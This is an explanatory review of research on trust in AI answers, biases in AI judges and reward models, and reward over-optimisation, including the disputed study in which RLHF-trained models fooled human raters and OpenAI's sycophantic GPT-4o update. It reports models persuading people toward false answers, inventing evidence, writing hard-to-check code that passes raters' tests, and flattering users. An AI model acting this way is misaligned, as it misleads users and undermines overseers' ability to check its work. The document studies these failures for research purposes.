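In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested how reference links affect people's trust in AI answers. Their 4,927 participants, a representative sample of American adults, read answers that Google's AI had given to nine questions about public issues, such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Some saw the answers with links and others without. The researchers randomly varied whether the links were valid or were broken or invented. Links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and it made no difference whether the links were valid.

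People who saw links also clicked more and spent longer on the answers than people who saw none. They could have discovered the bad references, and some may have, but on average this did not change their trust. The effect of links was larger among people without a college degree and people who had not worked in technology. It also varied by subject and was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions.

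Li and Aral also tested answers with orange highlighting where the AI was unsure, and answers that added green highlighting where it was confident. Both versions lowered trust compared with the same answer without highlighting, though the version with green lowered it less. A company that judged its designs only by how much people trusted the answers would therefore add links, whether or not they worked, and leave out the signs of doubt.

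Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recorded how often people looked at the references. They asked 303 people to type in ten questions of their own and rate ChatGPT's answers for trust from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. The citations were either search results relevant to the answer or random links from other participants' questions.

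Answers with citations earned more trust than answers without, and one citation worked as well as five. This fits the idea that voters care mainly about whether an answer has any references. Random citations earned less trust than relevant ones, unlike the invalid links in Li and Aral's experiment. Readers could tell from the web address alone that a random link led to a page about another subject, but an invented reference with a plausible title has no such clue.

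Participants looked at a citation in only about 10% of the answers that had any (193 of 1,976). Ding and colleagues counted a participant as looking if they moved the mouse over the citation number, which revealed the web address. Participants could do this without opening the page or comparing it with the answer, so the share of answers they checked was probably even lower.

People who looked at random citations rated their trust in the answer at 7.55 on average, about the same as for answers without citations (7.73). Looking may have cancelled the trust that a bad citation added. But Ding and colleagues suggest that the people who looked may have been more doubtful from the start, and the experiment did not assign anyone to look.

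Together, these experiments make it more plausible that irrelevant citations helped answers win votes on Search Arena. The evidence is indirect, because participants rated their trust in one answer at a time, while voters could compare two.

### Assistants that are always wrong

People who cannot judge a single answer might still learn over time which assistant deserves their trust. Goldman thought a track record might be a novice's best evidence about an expert. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can learn an AI assistant's track record from talking to it.

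In the first two experiments, psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were. They got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers had told the model to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as possible, using false information if necessary.

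On the first four questions, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. It agreed with the student's own answer on two of the four, so students could not judge it by how often it agreed with them. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the student, and the researchers recorded how often students switched to its answer. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second.

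A third experiment, with 420 students, assigned this feedback at random and made the test harder. The fifth question was now the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Some students had a conversation, while others saw only a one-line hint that named an answer without reasons.

| Fifth question | Feedback on earlier questions | Switched, after an assistant that was always right | Switched, after an assistant that was always wrong |
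|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure, conversation | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure, conversation | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student sure and right, conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student sure and right, conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Student sure and right, one-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Student sure and right, one-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times out of four was about as persuasive as one that had been right every time, since the gap between 38% and 48% is small enough to be chance. With feedback, students adjusted, but not completely. When they were unsure of their own answer, 61% still followed an assistant that they had just seen fail four times. If they had judged it by its record alone, they would have chosen the opposite answer, because each question had only two possible answers.

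Feedback also made a good record more dangerous. In the third experiment, students were on average 95% sure of their own fifth answer, which was correct. Yet the assistant persuaded two thirds of those who had seen it succeed four times to give up that answer. Their trust was reasonable given what they had seen, but they could not tell from a good record whether the next answer was false.

Students' trust in the assistant was high from the first conversation and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. In a fourth experiment, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time, and a good record helped the AI advisers more. Of the advisers' tactics, flattery was most closely associated with success.

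The students were better at telling whether the assistant was right when they knew something about the question. Their first conversation, before the assistant had a track record, was about a question they had felt confident about. Over the first two experiments, an assistant that disagreed with them persuaded them 84% of the time when it was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong. Correct answers lost this advantage on the fifth question, where the students were unsure. In the experiment with feedback, they switched 76% of the time when the assistant was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

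The participants were students at one university who were not allowed to look anything up, and the assistant had instructions to mislead them. Ordinary assistants are seldom wrong so consistently, but their users also seldom get such quick and clear feedback. Jones and colleagues note that people mostly ask AI about things they do not know, and that the results of financial, dietary or career advice may come late or have many other causes.

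The shifts were also unusually large. On the fifth question of the first experiment, students' confidence moved 33 points towards the assistant's answer, while Jones and colleagues put the usual change in comparable studies, including one by Hackenburg and colleagues from 2025, at about 10 points. This may be partly because people hold political opinions more firmly than guesses about physics puzzles. But Jones and colleagues also cite two 2026 studies by Hackenburg and colleagues in which AI influenced people's political opinions as effectively as expert political consultants and expert debaters. Levy's objection to judging experts by their performance in debate applies to such a system too, since being persuasive does not show that it is right.

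## What do AI judges and reward models respond to, and can it be corrected?

Plausible text can lead AI judges to abandon correct verdicts, much as a persuasive assistant can lead people to abandon correct answers. Researchers can isolate this effect more easily in models, because a model can judge the same answer hundreds of times, with different wording around it, without remembering its earlier verdicts.

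### What a plausible explanation does

Cai and colleagues did this by showing 14 judges the same answers with different explanations. The main part of their benchmark, JUPE, has 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures in which models tend to see things that aren't there. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini got 84 right and 96 wrong. The judges, who could see the images, rated each answer definitely correct, probably correct, probably incorrect or definitely incorrect.

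Some explanations were plain justifications, and others were the step-by-step reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini produced with its answer. A third group consisted of that reasoning rewritten with one of 41 persuasion techniques, such as compliments, threats or expert endorsement. The two controls were an empty explanation, which mentioned "key visual elements" without naming any, and reasoning from another question in the same field.

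| Explanation shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | | |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Empty | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Borrowed from another question | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

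The judges were poor at the task even without explanations. They rejected fewer than half of the wrong answers, and their average rates correspond to a d′ of only about 0.5. Plausible explanations made them more lenient but did not clearly change how well they told right answers from wrong ones, since the small changes in d′ could be due to chance.

Even when a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", adding a plausible explanation led it to accept the answer 36% to 39% of the time, compared with 10% for an empty explanation.

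Suppose a company uses such a judge to grade a model that gets half of its answers right. At the average rates in the table, the judge would accept 67% of the answers if they came without justifications and 79% if they came with plain ones. Adding justifications would therefore raise the model's apparent accuracy by 12 points, even though it would still get only half of its answers right.

In the controls, empty explanations made the judges slightly stricter, so the mere presence of an explanation cannot account for the leniency. Borrowed explanations made them reject more than half of the right answers, even though an irrelevant explanation doesn't make an answer wrong. Their verdicts depended heavily on whether the text supported the answer, although their task was to decide whether the image did.

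Three models rated how much persuasive rhetoric each technique added, and the ratings did not correlate with the technique's effect on the judges. Threats, rated highest, lowered the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers by 15.2 points, and dense information, rated lowest, lowered it by 14.4. A judge that had learned to ignore threats and flattery might therefore still be persuaded by a plain justification for a wrong answer.

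Knowing the right answer only partly protected judges from persuasive explanations. On JUPE's 70 easier questions, the judges answered 93% correctly themselves and rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers. Persuasive explanations lowered the rejection rate to 77%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had answered all 70 correctly, but its rejection rate still fell by about six points.

The effect was larger when the answer and explanation formed one continuous response, as they usually do in a chatbot. In a test with six of the judges, explanations in this format raised the average rating of wrong answers by 20 to 23 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 14 when the two were separate.

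In another test, on everyday photographs, the researchers drew a red box around the object named in the answer, whether or not the answer was right. The box looked like evidence but showed only where the object was. The judges rejected 73% of wrong answers shown alone, 57.5% of those shown with only a justification, and 50.3% of those shown with both a justification and a box.

Two judges did not become more lenient on the main questions. Plausible explanations hardly changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgments. They made GPT-5.6 Luna better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but empty explanations helped about as much, so the content was probably not the reason. On the photographs, Luna also rejected fewer wrong answers when they came with explanations.

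The other judges were Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, and eight smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download. The rate at which judges rejected wrong answers fell by about 20 points for the open-weight models and by 4 to 13 points for these four commercial models. The study did not include any Claude models or any of the newer GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models.

JUPE also ran the commercial judges at their lowest reasoning settings, which may matter more than the choice of models. The researchers had kept only questions that GPT-5.4 answered correctly when it could reason at length, yet GPT-5.4 got only 58.9% right as a judge. JUPE is therefore better evidence about judges that do little reasoning than about the best ones available.

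### When only the style changes

An explanation adds content to an answer, so JUPE does not isolate style. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite 600 research ideas from conference papers. Some versions changed only the style, by making the idea longer, grander or more confident, or by stressing its novelty or uses. Others changed the substance, by removing supporting detail, adding a logical flaw or adding useful information. A few changed both, for instance by presenting a flawed idea with great confidence.

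When only the style changed, four general-purpose judges changed their scores by an average of 0.57 points. They scored the version with better substance higher in only 50% of comparisons. When a strong idea was in plain prose and a weak one was in persuasive prose, they scored the strong idea higher 55% of the time. Ties counted as failures, so these rates don't necessarily mean the judges were guessing. A judge that often gave both versions the same score could do this badly without ever preferring the worse one.

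Some of the score changes were reasonable. Style affected the clarity scores most, and clarity depends partly on the writing. Human reviewers also thought that about one in ten of the rewrites meant to change only the style had changed the quality of the idea.

Still, small changes in score can decide which ideas get tested. When the researchers ranked all 600 ideas, a change of style replaced about 16% of the top 30 on average. A laboratory that could test only the top 30 would have swapped about five of them because of the wording.

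### What different judges value

Two AI judges may disagree because they see different qualities in the answers, or because they value the same qualities differently. To separate these explanations, *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers. The judges chose an overall winner for each pair and compared the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, specificity and correctness.

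Nineteen of the judges split 8 to 11 over two answers about home workouts. All 19 rated one answer more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight rated the other more insightful. Such agreement was typical. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons.

To estimate what each judge valued, the researchers predicted its overall choices from its attribute judgments:

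P(judge prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇))

Here d₁ to d₈₇ record which answer has more of each attribute, the weights w₁ to w₈₇ show how strongly each attribute predicts the judge's choice, and b is a constant. A judge's weights were similar when the researchers estimated them from different halves of the data, but weights differed considerably between judges. Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

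Judges that chose different winners agreed 91.5% of the time about which answer was more harmful, but only 64.2% of the time about which was more factually accurate, where chance would give 50%. Agreement on accuracy is low partly because these are only the pairs where judges chose different winners, and disagreeing about accuracy often leads them to do so. But low agreement also makes sense for judges that cannot look anything up, since they can see whether an answer is specific but often not whether it is accurate.

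Hou and colleagues found a similar problem with references. They asked four open-weight AI judges to choose between pairs of scientific answers that researchers had judged for SciArena and ResearchQA. Unlike the researchers, the AI judges could not open the sources.

On SciArena, having citations one standard deviation more diverse than its rival's made an answer 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points more likely to win with the AI judges, compared with 1.8 points with people. This gap did not appear on ResearchQA, where people favoured diverse citations at least as strongly as the AI judges did. But people there also disliked citations that did not match the reference list, and none of the AI judges clearly shared that dislike.

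The team then damaged some of the reference lists but left the answers unchanged. Wrong publication years or scrambled titles lowered an answer's chance of winning by 6 to 20 points. Swapping the links so that they no longer matched the titles lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, and the effect was clear for only two of the four judges. Unlike a scrambled title, which is obvious on the page, a swapped link may be hard to notice without opening it.

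The judges penalized answers more for random past years than for impossible future ones. They may have been reacting less to whether a date was possible than to how old the paper looked.

### An exam graded by a committee and by an AI

Comparing an AI judge with experts who have studied the same texts closely can show how much the judge misses. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025), three models took the exam for members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. For the written part, each model drafted a legal judgment. The official examining committee graded the drafts, and so did GPT-4o, using criteria taken from the committee's documents.

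| Author of the draft | Grader | Legal provisions (out of 30) | All substance (out of 90) | Language (out of 10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Committee | 0 | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | 28 | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Committee | 0 | 23 | 7 | 30 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 28 | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | Committee | 0 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Bielik 2.6 | GPT-4o | 28 | 77 | 8 | 85 |

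The pass mark was 50. GPT-4o's and the committee's assessments of the two better drafts were close on language but far apart on the law. GPT-4o had the correct legal analysis to compare the drafts with, but apparently made little use of it.

Three drafts is a small sample, GPT-4o is now an old model, and the committee knew that AI had written the drafts, which may have made it harsher. But bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the committee identified specific errors. Claude's draft cited articles that do not exist, and GPT-4.1's addressed a legal problem that was not in the case. The committee members themselves at first thought the drafts looked sound, and noticed the errors only when they read more closely.

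### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Developers usually test an AI judge by counting how often it agrees with people. A judge can do well while relying on a poor cue if the better answers in the test usually have that cue.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Experts preferred the second of two answers, mainly because the first left out the product's name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also preferred the second answer. But o3 identified both faults in the first, while o3-mini cited the second answer's emoji in its favor, along with a heading that read "Under 100 Characters", which it treated as evidence that the advertisements were short enough.

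To measure this, the researchers split the experts' comments into separate reasons and asked each judge for its five main reasons. Another model then matched the two lists. Rationale consistency is the average share of the experts' reasons that the judge also gave:

RC = (1/N) Σ (S_k / H_k)

H_k is the number of reasons the experts gave in comparison k, and S_k is the number of those reasons the judge matched, with partial credit. N is the number of comparisons. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one expert reason, so a vague remark cannot count several times. In the advertising example, o3 matched three of the experts' four reasons, and o3-mini matched none.

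The best of 19 models scored only about 0.4. The model o3-mini scored almost half as high as o3, although the two agreed with people's verdicts about equally often.

A judge can score low and still have reasoned well, if it had good reasons that the experts left out. A judge's stated reasons may also differ from what produced its verdict. The measure is most useful for comparing judges that reach similar verdicts. In that comparison, o3-mini's lower score can't be a side effect of choosing the wrong answers more often.

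Training can make the problem worse. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge only for picking the answer people preferred, its rationale consistency fell from 25% to 21%. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The researchers found that the judge had stopped checking carefully and relied on easier cues that earned almost the same reward.

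Models are less likely to reach a right answer through flawed reasoning when there are many possible answers. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), models often chose the preferred response but gave a flawed critique. In mathematics, they very rarely reached a correct answer through invalid reasoning. A model choosing between two responses can be right half the time by luck, which seldom happens when the answer must be an exact number.

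### Instructions and warnings

The easiest correction is to tell the judge to be careful. Cai and colleagues tried this with ten of their judges by adding one sentence to the instructions. The d′ values below follow from the average rates.

| What the judge saw | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 40.2% | 22.5% | 0.51 |
| Answer with a persuasive explanation | 24.4% | 11.3% | 0.52 |
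| The same, with an instruction to be conservative | 30.4% | 14.3% | 0.55 |
| The same, with an instruction to work out its own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% | 0.51 |

Telling the judge to be conservative undid a little over a third of the damage, and having it solve the question first undid about a fifth. Warning the judge that the explanation might bias it had almost no effect.

The instructions mostly made the judges stricter, not better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Gemma 3 12B reacted most strongly to the instruction to be conservative. It rejected 48.5% of the wrong answers, up from 25.8%, but also 24.8% of the right ones, up from 9.8%, so its d′, which measures how well it separates the two, stayed at 0.64. The added strictness may still be useful if accepting a wrong answer would do serious harm.

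Hiding the explanation restored more of the lost rejections of wrong answers than any instruction did, but it also made the judges reject more right answers. This doesn't help when the explanation is part of what the judge has to assess, as with a mathematical proof or a legal opinion.

Telling judges to ignore style did not work much better. When Ji and colleagues asked their judges to consider the influence of style before scoring, the average results barely changed, and one small judge, Qwen3.5-4B, got worse on all three measures. Hou and colleagues added a sentence about length bias to their judges' instructions, and at least 97% of the verdicts stayed the same.

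Asking a judge to reason step by step doesn't solve the problem either. In JUPE, six open-weight judges rated wrong answers, both with and without explanations, higher on average when they reasoned before giving a verdict. These were fairly small models prompted to reason, so the result may not hold for models trained to reason at length.

### Training and statistical correction

Developers can also train a judge on pairs of texts that differ only in style and reward it for giving both the same score. Ji and colleagues used a related method that leaves the judge unchanged. They trained a small add-on model to identify the style of a research idea and flag what the judge should disregard, such as extra length that adds no substance.

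With this help, the four general-purpose judges gave the version with better substance a higher score in 76% of comparisons, up from 50%. They scored strong ideas in plain prose above weak ones in persuasive prose 90% of the time, up from 55%. But they became only slightly less sensitive to style. Changing only the style still moved scores by 0.50 points, down from 0.57, and one judge, Qwen3.5-27B, became more sensitive to style.

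Corrections can also go too far. When the researchers used a general language model instead of the trained add-on to describe the style, style changes moved the scores by 1.00 point, nearly twice as much as with no correction. The judges apparently began to penalise the styles they had rewarded before.

A judge can also seem unbiased because it gives everything the same score. Style hardly affected the scores from OpenReviewer, a model trained to review scientific papers, when it was also given related literature from the field, but it never gave the idea with better substance a higher score. Tests of a correction therefore need to measure whether the judge still scores better substance higher, as well as whether style has stopped affecting its scores.

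Statistical methods correct an AI judge's results without changing the judge. The style adjustment that researchers use for human votes also works for AI verdicts, but it corrects only the ranking and cannot identify which individual verdicts were wrong.

Cao and colleagues kept each judge's 87 attribute judgments and learned new weights for them from the labels in each dataset. Average agreement with those labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Reweighting worked better than retraining the judge itself for all four models they tried when they used 256 labels per dataset, but retraining was better for three of the four when they used all the labels.

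The new weights may not favour substance. The gain shrinks to 4.0 points without RM-Bench, a dataset whose labels are easy to predict from clear differences in style. Many of the other labels record what people or AI models preferred, so a judge that matches those labels more often may just have learned the same biases.

Wang and colleagues tried to correct the judge's reasons as well as its verdicts. They multiplied the reward for the right verdict by a score for matching the experts' reasons, so a judge that got either completely wrong received no reward. Rationale consistency rose to 37%, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. The larger of their two judges averaged 84.6% accuracy on two difficult benchmarks, compared with 80.3% when trained on verdicts alone.

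Rewarding the judge only for its reasons failed, because it then gave verdicts that contradicted them. The method also needs experts to write down their reasons, and Wang and colleagues doubt that current models can write these in the experts' place.

### Why no correction is complete

Removing a cue also removes any information it carries about quality. Longer answers are sometimes better because they cover more, and a judge that ignores length loses that evidence.

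Suppose a judge's reading of the content would by itself give a d′ of 1, and length would by itself give a d′ of 0.5. If the two are independent, the best judge counts length half as heavily as content. If s is the d′ that length really has in a new set of answers, which is negative when shorter answers tend to be right, that judge's overall d′ is

d′ = (1 + 0.5s) / √1.25

The table shows how often the judge would be right if half the answers were correct and the judge favoured neither verdict.

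| Relation between length and correctness | Judge that uses length | Judge that ignores length |
|---|---|---|
| As expected (s = 0.5) | 71.2% | 69.1% |
| None (s = 0) | 67.3% | 69.1% |
| Reversed (s = −0.5) | 63.1% | 69.1% |

A judge that ignores length loses about two points when length is informative, but gains six when the relation has reversed. Whether to ignore length therefore depends on the answers the judge will see. Cao and colleagues found that the preferred answers tended to be the wordier ones in one dataset and the less wordy ones in another.

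Designers can also remove only the cues they know about. Skywork, the only one of Hou and colleagues' four judges trained specifically as a reward model, showed no clear preference for longer answers. But on SciArena it favoured diverse citations, and an answer one standard deviation ahead in the number of citations was 12.8 points less likely to win. Someone who tested only for length bias would have missed both preferences.

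Even a long list of cues may leave out the one that influences a judge. In JUPE, the judges were just as lenient when the explanation used none of the 41 listed persuasion techniques, which would have been an obvious list to train against. People who set out to fool AI judges have often succeeded, and they have good reason to look for cues that nobody has listed.

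## What happens when a model is trained to please a judge that cannot check?

People who want to fool an AI judge look for cues that raise its scores. Training has much the same effect even when nobody intends to deceive, because it makes whatever earned a high score more likely in later answers. A cue that is good evidence when a reader only chooses among finished answers can therefore stop being evidence once a model has been trained to suit that reader.

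Training directly raises only an automatic score that stands in for human approval. Wen and colleagues point out that this approval can itself differ from correctness.

### Where the effort goes

Suppose a judge scores answers like this:

score = correctness + ½ × style

Three people who have never heard of the judge write answers. The careful author earns 8 points for correctness and 6 for style, the average author 5 and 4, and the careless author 2 and 2. The judge gives them total scores of 11, 7 and 3, which ranks them correctly. Counting style does no harm here because the more careful authors also write better.

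Now suppose a model has 100 units of effort to spend on raising its score. A point of correctness costs 10 units and a point of style costs 1. ("Effort" stands for how hard it is for training to find a change that improves the answers in that respect.)

| Effort on correctness | Effort on style | Correctness | Style | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 5 | 50 | 30 |
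| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

A unit of effort adds 0.1 to the score if it goes into correctness and 0.5 if it goes into style, so all of it goes into style. This happens even though the judge gives correctness twice the weight of style, because the same effort improves style ten times as much as correctness. Effort on correctness would add more to the score only if style's weight were below 0.1.

The result is less extreme if the judge stops rewarding style at some point. If it ignores style beyond 20 points, for example, the model spends 20 units of effort on style and the other 80 on correctness. But if the judge cannot perceive correctness at all, effort spent on correctness does not raise the score, however easy correctness is to achieve.

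### Goodhart's law and over-optimisation

The general principle is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this happens to reward models. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used those pairs to train and test smaller reward models.

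Gao and colleagues then optimised answers against the smaller models using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Reinforcement learning changes the model that writes the answers. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the true score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. The researchers call this over-optimisation.

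They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised answers have moved from the model's original ones. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, the true score follows

R = d(α − βd)

where α reflects the early gains and β how quickly they wear off. Setting the slope, α − 2βd, to zero puts the peak at d = α/2β. For reinforcement learning, the researchers replaced βd with β ln d. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25, for best-of-n sampling.

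| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | True score (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

Random error in the proxy explains only part of this pattern. If the proxy is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves centred on zero, then an answer with proxy score x has an expected true score of

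x × Var(true) / [Var(true) + Var(noise)]

When the noise and the true score have equal variances, only half of the apparent gain is real. The true score still rises whenever the proxy does, so this kind of noise cannot make it fall. A fall must have another cause, such as a feature that goes with quality only within its usual range. For example, longer answers may be better up to a page but worse at ten pages, and optimisation can push answers well past the lengths that raters compared.

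Larger reward models and more training data gave higher true scores and less over-optimisation. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the useful amount of optimisation depends on the amount of feedback. They treat the true scores of possible answers as random draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of m draws lies at most about σ√(2 ln m) above the average. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers, so even someone who used it perfectly could not expect to beat the best of 2M draws. A separate argument shows that moving the model by a KL divergence of K can gain at most σ√(2K). Leaving out a term for how many of the answers suit a given question, the limit is roughly

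gain ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln M)

Developers should therefore let K grow only about as fast as ln M. Stopping much earlier misses possible gains, and going much further risks over-optimising. More feedback helps, but slowly, since going from 1,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the square root of ln M by only 35%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of truth, this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

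In both studies, the labels came from the true scores, sometimes with random noise. Human raters can also make systematic errors. If they always favour answers with links but don't open the links, collecting more comparisons will teach the reward model the same preference rather than correct it.

### An experiment with human raters

Over-optimisation does less harm if people can see that the answers have become worse. Wen and colleagues used a reading task and a programming task to test whether training against a proxy could also mislead people.

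In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The judges were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but had only three minutes. They earned $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

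The researchers trained the reading model against two reward models. The task-specific model was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the general model on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, to imitate the few simple tests that raters wrote in the pilot study. This reward predicted a rater's verdict almost as well as another rater's verdict did (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63).

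| | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' verdicts that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 in programming. To make the comparison fair, the researchers calculated this share only for questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

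On the reading task, raters judging the model trained with the task-specific reward model became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, as well as more lenient. About half of the answers were right, so a rater who accepted everything would have been wrong about half the time, but these raters were wrong 58.5% of the time. Raters put in at least as much effort as before. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

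The trained reading model still invented evidence, but the evidence now fitted its answer. For instance, it might quote made-up statistics, where the untrained model had quoted something irrelevant or argued for both answers in turn. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, which raters found hard to read, so they relied on tests. One such program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear structure made the error easy to find.

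When the researchers rewarded true correctness in a further experiment, correctness rose and raters accepted far fewer additional wrong answers. The programming raters also became more confident and better calibrated. This suggests that the flawed proxy caused most of the damage, rather than training in general.

### What the critics found

Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll wanted to build on this experiment and reran its code for the reading task with the general reward model. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), they report that the proxy score rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original. But in each run, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

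They found that the code cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens before the model received them. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, with none of the passage. The trained model usually could not determine the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it. Training could therefore improve little except how convincing the arguments sounded.

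Fluri and colleagues say the original paper does not mention these features. They are right about the cut passages, but a table in the original paper's appendix lists the reward model's inputs, and the passage is not among them.

They then repeated the training, giving both models the full passage. They also replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. This time the proxy score and accuracy both rose, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%. In the original run, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

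This is strong evidence that the original reading result does not describe ordinary RLHF, but weaker evidence about what caused that result. When the critics removed the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the proxy score rose. So the new model or the new instructions had already removed the original pattern, and the critics did not test the two separately. This result does not support their claim that the missing text entirely explains the original pattern.

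They also reran only one of the three set-ups and had no human raters. A model that is right 72% of the time is more useful than one that is right half the time, but nobody measured whether its wrong answers had become more convincing.

Jiaxin Wen and the other original authors stand by their conclusion. They replied that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real raters with little time cannot check a long article either. They said they had only trained the model against a flawed judge, not trained it to deceive people. They pointed out that popular training software often cuts long texts, and that many companies cannot afford to train on full ones.

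The reply is reasonable for the judge, since many raters do grade answers without reading the sources. But it does not justify hiding most of the passage from the model being trained, because a company whose raters are in a hurry can still let its model read the document that a question is about. Fluri and colleagues add that the human judges in the earlier study that Wen's team cited had other help, such as a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine.

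The measurements of people are still valid. After the model had learned to argue without knowing the answer, these raters accepted many more of its wrong answers. The reading task shows what can happen when neither the model nor the judge can check an answer, but not how often real training is like that.

The programming result is less damaged. The study's code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions but left the rest complete. It also limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. The reward's flaw was that it relied on two easy tests, but this was close to what the human raters actually did. If the experiment with true correctness used the same shortened descriptions, the shortening alone cannot explain why raters did so much worse.

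The critics accept that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people, and that this has already happened in products, where the feedback came from users rather than hired raters. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), including Fluri, argue more generally that many studies of human-like misbehaviour in AI need stronger evidence before they can support critical safety decisions.

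### An update that users liked

The best-known case in a product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too sycophantic, meaning too inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

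The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test to confirm this and released the model because the users had responded well.

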